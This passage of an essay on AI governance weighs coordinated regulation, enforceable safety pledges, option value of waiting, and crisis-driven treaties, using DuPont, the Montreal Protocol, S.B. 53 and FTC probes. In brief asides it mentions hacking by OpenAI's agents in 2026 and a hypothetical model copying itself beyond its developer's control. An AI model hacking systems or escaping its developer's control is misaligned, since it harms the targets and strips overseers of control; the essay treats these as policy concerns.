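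The last rule makes both companies better off. Without it, each stops early because it pays the whole cost of an improvement but receives only half the revenue. Each would do more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. In this example, both prefer regulation to none as long as it makes each add more than 1 unit and fewer than 3, since above 3 the cost outweighs the gain.

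The result depends on customers paying for safety. They may well pay for a medical system that makes fewer mistakes, but much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who never bought the product. Companies will therefore welcome rules that make AI reliable more readily than rules that make them delay a profitable model. In June, OpenAI said that no "one lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace of AI. That is consistent with wanting a rule that binds both it and its rivals, though OpenAI gives up nothing by saying this before a rule exists.

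### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont had to choose between acting alone and waiting for regulation. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont responded by committing to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone.

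CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other products, because manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases or pumps. S.C. Johnson, which makes household products, dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975 and advertised the fact. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, ending a use that had accounted for about half of the country's CFC consumption. Few other countries followed. World production dipped, then grew again as companies found other uses for CFCs.

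Refrigerants were harder to replace, and DuPont let its research on substitutes lapse around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In September 1986 the company began supporting international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers had come to expect more rules at home whatever happened abroad, so a treaty that also bound their European competitors looked better than another American ban.

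Suppose, using invented numbers, that DuPont earned 10 from CFCs. If it switched alone to a more expensive substitute, customers would buy from its competitors and it might earn 3. If every company had to switch, it might earn 12, because it was good at making new chemicals. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe make a similar argument in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in the ban. The early American rule added to the ban's appeal by making DuPont fear being regulated alone.

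Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Yet when three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise in early March 1988, its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and nine days after the report DuPont announced it would phase out production. The promise gave the senators something to cite, but DuPont honoured it only once the evidence was overwhelming and a treaty covered its rivals.

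The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from them, and restrictions on exports and on products containing the gases followed. A small country that waited would lose its suppliers and customers. China and India were large enough to hold out, and they did better by doing so. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

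AI companies have no cheap substitute that does the same job without the danger, as spray-can makers had with hydrocarbons. A company with better safety methods than its rivals could still profit, as DuPont did, from a rule requiring everyone to use those methods. Governments could also copy the trade measures, for example by letting only companies that accept a limit buy the most advanced chips. Signing late would then hurt most developers, but one with its own supply of chips could hold out for better terms.

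### Making a pledge enforceable

A company's promise to the public is usually not a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return. But a company can make the same promise to someone who has given it something. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed Delaware's attorney general not to object. She obtained conditions that let a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company halt a model's release. She had leverage only because the company wanted something from her, and it would have had less reason to agree once the restructuring was complete.

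Rivals could also sign contracts with each other, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products may break antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. They agree in advance to pause together.
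3. They hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires them to test and to pause.

Antitrust law mainly hinders the two versions in which competitors agree with each other. A legal requirement doesn't raise this problem, but companies then have to wait for the legislature to act, which a voluntary pledge was meant to avoid.

California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This turns a pledge into a legal duty without officials having to decide what a safe model is. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state could therefore fine a company for secretly ignoring a promise to pause, but not for openly dropping it, as Anthropic did less than two months after the law took effect. Fines for breaking specific promises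 also encourage companies to make vaguer ones. A legislature can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for what every framework must contain.

Consumer protection law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It has done this with privacy policies since the 1990s, even though companies published many of them voluntarily. The commission typically starts by ordering the company to change its practices, and can seek large fines later if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

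The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began looking into AI companies in the summer of 2026. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

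To use a safety pledge against a company, the commission would have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. Amodei's claim that responsible practices help win customers would support that argument. The commission would find it harder to act against a company whose promise about catastrophic risk no buyer had read, or one that announced a change of policy before acting on it. A company that had never promised anything would be safest, so enforcement that depends on voluntary pledges can discourage companies from making them.

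## What waiting can gain

Companies may avoid making safety pledges because a regulator could hold them to what they promise. Governments have a better reason to delay AI rules and treaties: they may not yet know what to put in them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), governments can steer a technology easily while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow", because people have built businesses and habits around the technology.

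The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Leach (2026) quotes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, wrote that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. People often treat this as an argument for acting early, but having more choice is of little use to a government that doesn't know what to choose.

Early on, a government also depends on others for its knowledge of AI. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators were learning about AI largely from the companies they might regulate. A few years' delay would give a legislature time to hire its own experts.

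Rules written too early can also miss their target. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping. Personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the best reasoning models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

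Governments have handled many new technologies better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, they controlled most pollution from new products because chemists already understood how the pollutants did harm. Nuclear accidents are much harder to predict, but they can happen only at a few plants with expert operators, so governments could require several layers of protection at each one.

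The article lists AI among the hardest technologies to manage because the name covers so many different activities. This is true of AI's uses, but training a frontier model is more like running a nuclear plant, since only a few companies do it and they need very large data centres. The dilemma is therefore a better reason to delay regulating uses than to delay regulating training.

### The price of a wrong rule

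Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a proposed AI rule has a 60% chance of being right, in which case it is worth 10. If it is wrong, it costs 6. Adopting it now is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6

If a year's wait would reveal whether the rule is right, the government could adopt it only if it is. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 3.6 for acting now, so the option value is 2.4. But the government may lose its leverage during the year, for example because a rival no longer needs a deal. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − q), which is more than 3.6 only if q is below 40%.

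Now suppose the government can undo a wrong rule, which reduces the total loss from the mistake from 6 to 1. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, and waiting is better only if q is below about 7%.

The question may also remain unsettled after a year. Waiting is worth less if the government has only an even chance of learning the answer and will adopt the rule if it doesn't.

| Can the government undo a wrong rule? | Chance of learning the answer in a year | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if no leverage is lost | Waiting is better if q is below |
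|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 40% |
| No | 50% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Yes, at a total cost of 1 | 100% | 5.6 | 6.0 | 7% |
| Yes, at a total cost of 1 | 50% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 3% |

The case for waiting is strongest when the rule is probably wrong. If its chance of being right is below 37.5%, adopting it now is worse than never adopting it, whatever happens to the government's leverage.

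Much therefore depends on how hard rules are to undo. Winter and Bullock think rules are harder to undo than people expect, and point out that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. The EU, by contrast, postponed part of its AI Act about two years after passing it. Treaties are usually harder to change than US or EU law because other governments have to agree. A government could reasonably pass a flexible domestic law now and wait to sign a permanent treaty.

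### Learning about a risky technology

Option value also applies to the decision whether to use AI at all. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but could prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and they continue to suffer the damage. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

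In their illustration, the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should switch when:

Extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × total future loss if it can't

The old technology improves by 2% a year, and half the sectors that have switched would be unable to go back. With these values, sectors should switch after roughly the following number of years:

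| Damage each year after a disaster | If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output | 18 | 9 |
| Three times its output | 35 | 48 |
| Five times its output | 43 | 59 |

Faster progress brings the switch forward in the safest sectors but delays it in the dangerous ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the delay. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when output is growing quickly, society loses little by waiting a few years compared with what it stands to gain later.

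The dates are only illustrative, and companies have not waited for them. Leach cites a McKinsey estimate that about 78% of American businesses already use AI for at least one purpose.

This argument supports delaying the use of AI, and that delay may require early rules. Companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they switch to AI too soon if nobody stops them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A government that postpones such rules keeps its legal options open, but may later find that whole sectors can't go back to older technology.

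The result also assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers harms that become visible only when people use the technology, so people learn nothing about them by waiting.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. People then know whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 60% chance of a safe second period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the trial is worth 0.34 overall. If they could not stop, using it in both periods would lose 0.38 on average.

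Both assumptions are realistic for some harms. Testers can discover that a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities before its release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos, but no laboratory test can show what chatbots will do to schools over ten years. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause. That makes sense for schools, where a failed trial harms few people, but much less sense for a model that could copy itself beyond its developer's control, because even a small trial could have unlimited effects.

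### Agreements that had to wait

Waiting can also make other governments more willing to agree. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that meaningful agreements on AI are nearly impossible before AI has caused serious trouble. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, and neither it nor China wants inspectors to see its most valuable models. Other governments disagree about how much AI matters.

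Even a good early agreement might not last, because governments change their priorities as they learn what AI can do. Leicht describes how the EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. Once AI became a mainstream political subject, senior politicians reopened compromises officials had already made, and the law almost failed.

Leicht's example of a late success is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The leading naval powers kept racing to build warships for years after the First World War, despite the expense. They agreed to stop only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. In bargaining terms, both countries' breakdown payoffs had fallen, so a deal was worth more to them. An AI race could become similarly unaffordable if companies and governments spent far more on data centres than they earned from them.

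The delay did little lasting harm to the naval powers' ability to make a deal, because governments can scrap battleships, unlike the knowledge of how to train a dangerous model. The treaty limited only some kinds of warship, so it is better evidence that an opportunity for agreement can come late than that waiting produces good terms.

Leicht expects future AI agreements to be narrow responses to particular events, like the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. That deal had American, Chinese and Russian support, but it did not last. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a similarly narrow channel for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that the United States sees some value in talking to other countries about AI.

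### Rules that followed a crisis

Chatham House makes a similar prediction about AI, arguing from history that lasting international rules more often follow a disaster than come from foresight alone. In its own examples, the outcome depends heavily on what governments had prepared.

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Binding conventions on nuclear safety |
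| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20 and a forum for financial regulators | Stricter bank rules and a new Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A new British cyber agency, but no international body with authority over such attacks | Reforms in Britain and very few international rules |
| Covid-19 pandemic | The World Health Organization, which could not enforce its advice | An agreement that leaves critical points vague or non-binding |

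The scale of the harm explains little of this. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Chernobyl killed about 35 at the time and was expected to cause about 4,000 further deaths from cancer, yet it led to stronger international rules. Chatham House attributes the weak response to Covid-19 partly to disputes over where the disease came from, distrust of experts and rivalry over vaccines. An AI disaster could easily provoke the same disputes, especially if one country suspected another of causing it.

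Even the successes required early work. The United States led the drafting of a deal on hydrofluorocarbons years before governments were ready to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House wants governments to draft AI treaties in the same way, settling the main duties now and leaving formal approval for later. Governments may have less reason to hold out over a text that does not yet bind them, but for the same reason they might agree to a draft they would never sign.

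Rules made after a crisis are not necessarily good. Poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the new banking rules. Chatham House concedes that people still dispute how well the response worked. Leicht warns of another Treaty of Versailles, whose drafters ignored expert advice because they wanted to punish Germany.

A dramatic accident can draw attention away from larger dangers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Chernobyl's toll with an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, probably causing hundreds of thousands of deaths. The UCLA article credits strict precautions with making nuclear plants safe. Both claims can be true, since a rule that prevents accidents can also lead people to use a more harmful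 alternative.

### Whether an AI crisis would leave time

A crisis is useful only if it is bad enough to change governments' minds and still leaves them able to act. After the 2008 crash, Congress took until July 2010 to pass its main banking reform. AI systems might become many times more powerful in that much time, whereas banks did not. In Gan's main example, two rivals can enforce a pause for less than 19 months.

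The damage a crisis does also counts against waiting for one. In the example of the AI rule, suppose there is a 70% chance of a crisis that shows whether the rule is right and makes governments willing to adopt it. Without a crisis, they never adopt it. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, more than the 3.6 from acting now. But if the crisis does damage of 1 that an early rule would have prevented, waiting is worth only 0.7 × (6 − 1) = 3.5. If the crisis were a catastrophe rather than a limited one, waiting would be far worse.

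The security incidents of 2026, such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents, were a mild test of the crisis theory. The White House accord, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the latest frontier AI bills in Congress all came after the alarm over Mythos in April, but none yet limits what a developer may build.

It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused, because state laws and the November elections also influenced Congress. But the inquiry fits Chatham House's account well. The commission could start within months because it already had the power to investigate misleading claims, while lawmakers who wanted a new regulator were still circulating drafts.

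### Conditional commitments

Instead of choosing between a permanent rule now and no rule at all, governments can make a conditional commitment. Suppose the rule in the example takes effect only if a test detects a particular danger. The test gives the alarm in 90% of the cases where the rule would help, and a false alarm in 20% of the cases where it would do harm. The commitment is worth:

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 6 = 4.92

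This is more than the 3.6 from adopting the rule unconditionally, and waiting is better only if the chance of losing leverage is below 18%.

The governments still have to keep the promise when the alarm sounds, which is when they have the most to lose by keeping it. If they are less than about 73% likely to keep it, they would do better with an unconditional rule that they were certain to keep. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was also conditional, and the company withdrew it before having to pause.

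The test can also go out of date, as the cost threshold in S.B. 1047 would have done. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because it can act faster than a legislature. They accept that this gives more power to unelected officials. In a treaty, allowing updates would also give each government a chance to argue that the danger has not yet appeared.

### Review and expiry clauses

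A rule can also take effect at once but come up for review after a year. Suppose a right rule brings 1 in the first year and 9 afterwards, and a wrong rule costs 1 in the first year and 5 afterwards. By the end of the year everyone knows which it is, but there is a chance r that one party will block any vote to change what happens next. If the rule expires unless the parties renew it, it is worth:

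0.6 × (1 + 9 × (1 − r)) − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 − 5.4r

If it continues unless the parties repeal it, it is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (1 + 5r) = 5.6 − 2r

With a 30% chance of a blocked vote, the expiring rule is worth about 4 and the continuing one 5. Expiry is better only if the rule has less than about a 36% chance of being right. The 1899 balloon ban had an expiry date, while the Antarctic Treaty continues by default. However, if a continuing rule is bad, anyone who profits from it can keep it in force.

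A temporary halt worked for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s they stopped some experiments while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that public funding gave governments control over the research, and that the scientists belonged to a small, close community. AI companies are commercial rivals and would find it harder to stop together. The article also acknowledges that the scientists may have been lucky, because nobody could calculate the danger beforehand.

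### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. Governments would protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing, hire many more experts and require companies to report on their models. Most of these measures would place little burden on companies. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

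This work has to start early because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of handling secret information. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on it, because even a small chance of improving the transition to very powerful AI would justify the cost. Actual budgets are far smaller. In 2023, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major AI companies spend in a week. More money may not be enough, because government hiring is slow and companies can pay many times as much.

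The same capacity could make governments regulate too readily or help them abuse their power. Winter and Bullock say the US government appears to have misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal and want elected politicians to supervise the new agencies. But a slower, more closely supervised government could respond too late in a real emergency.

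Building capacity at home also does little to keep a foreign deal available. A government with excellent testers will know more about which limits it needs, so it is less likely to adopt a bad rule, and it can show a rival that it would detect cheating. But it can still lose leverage in the meantime if the rival catches up or pulls so far ahead that it no longer wants a deal.
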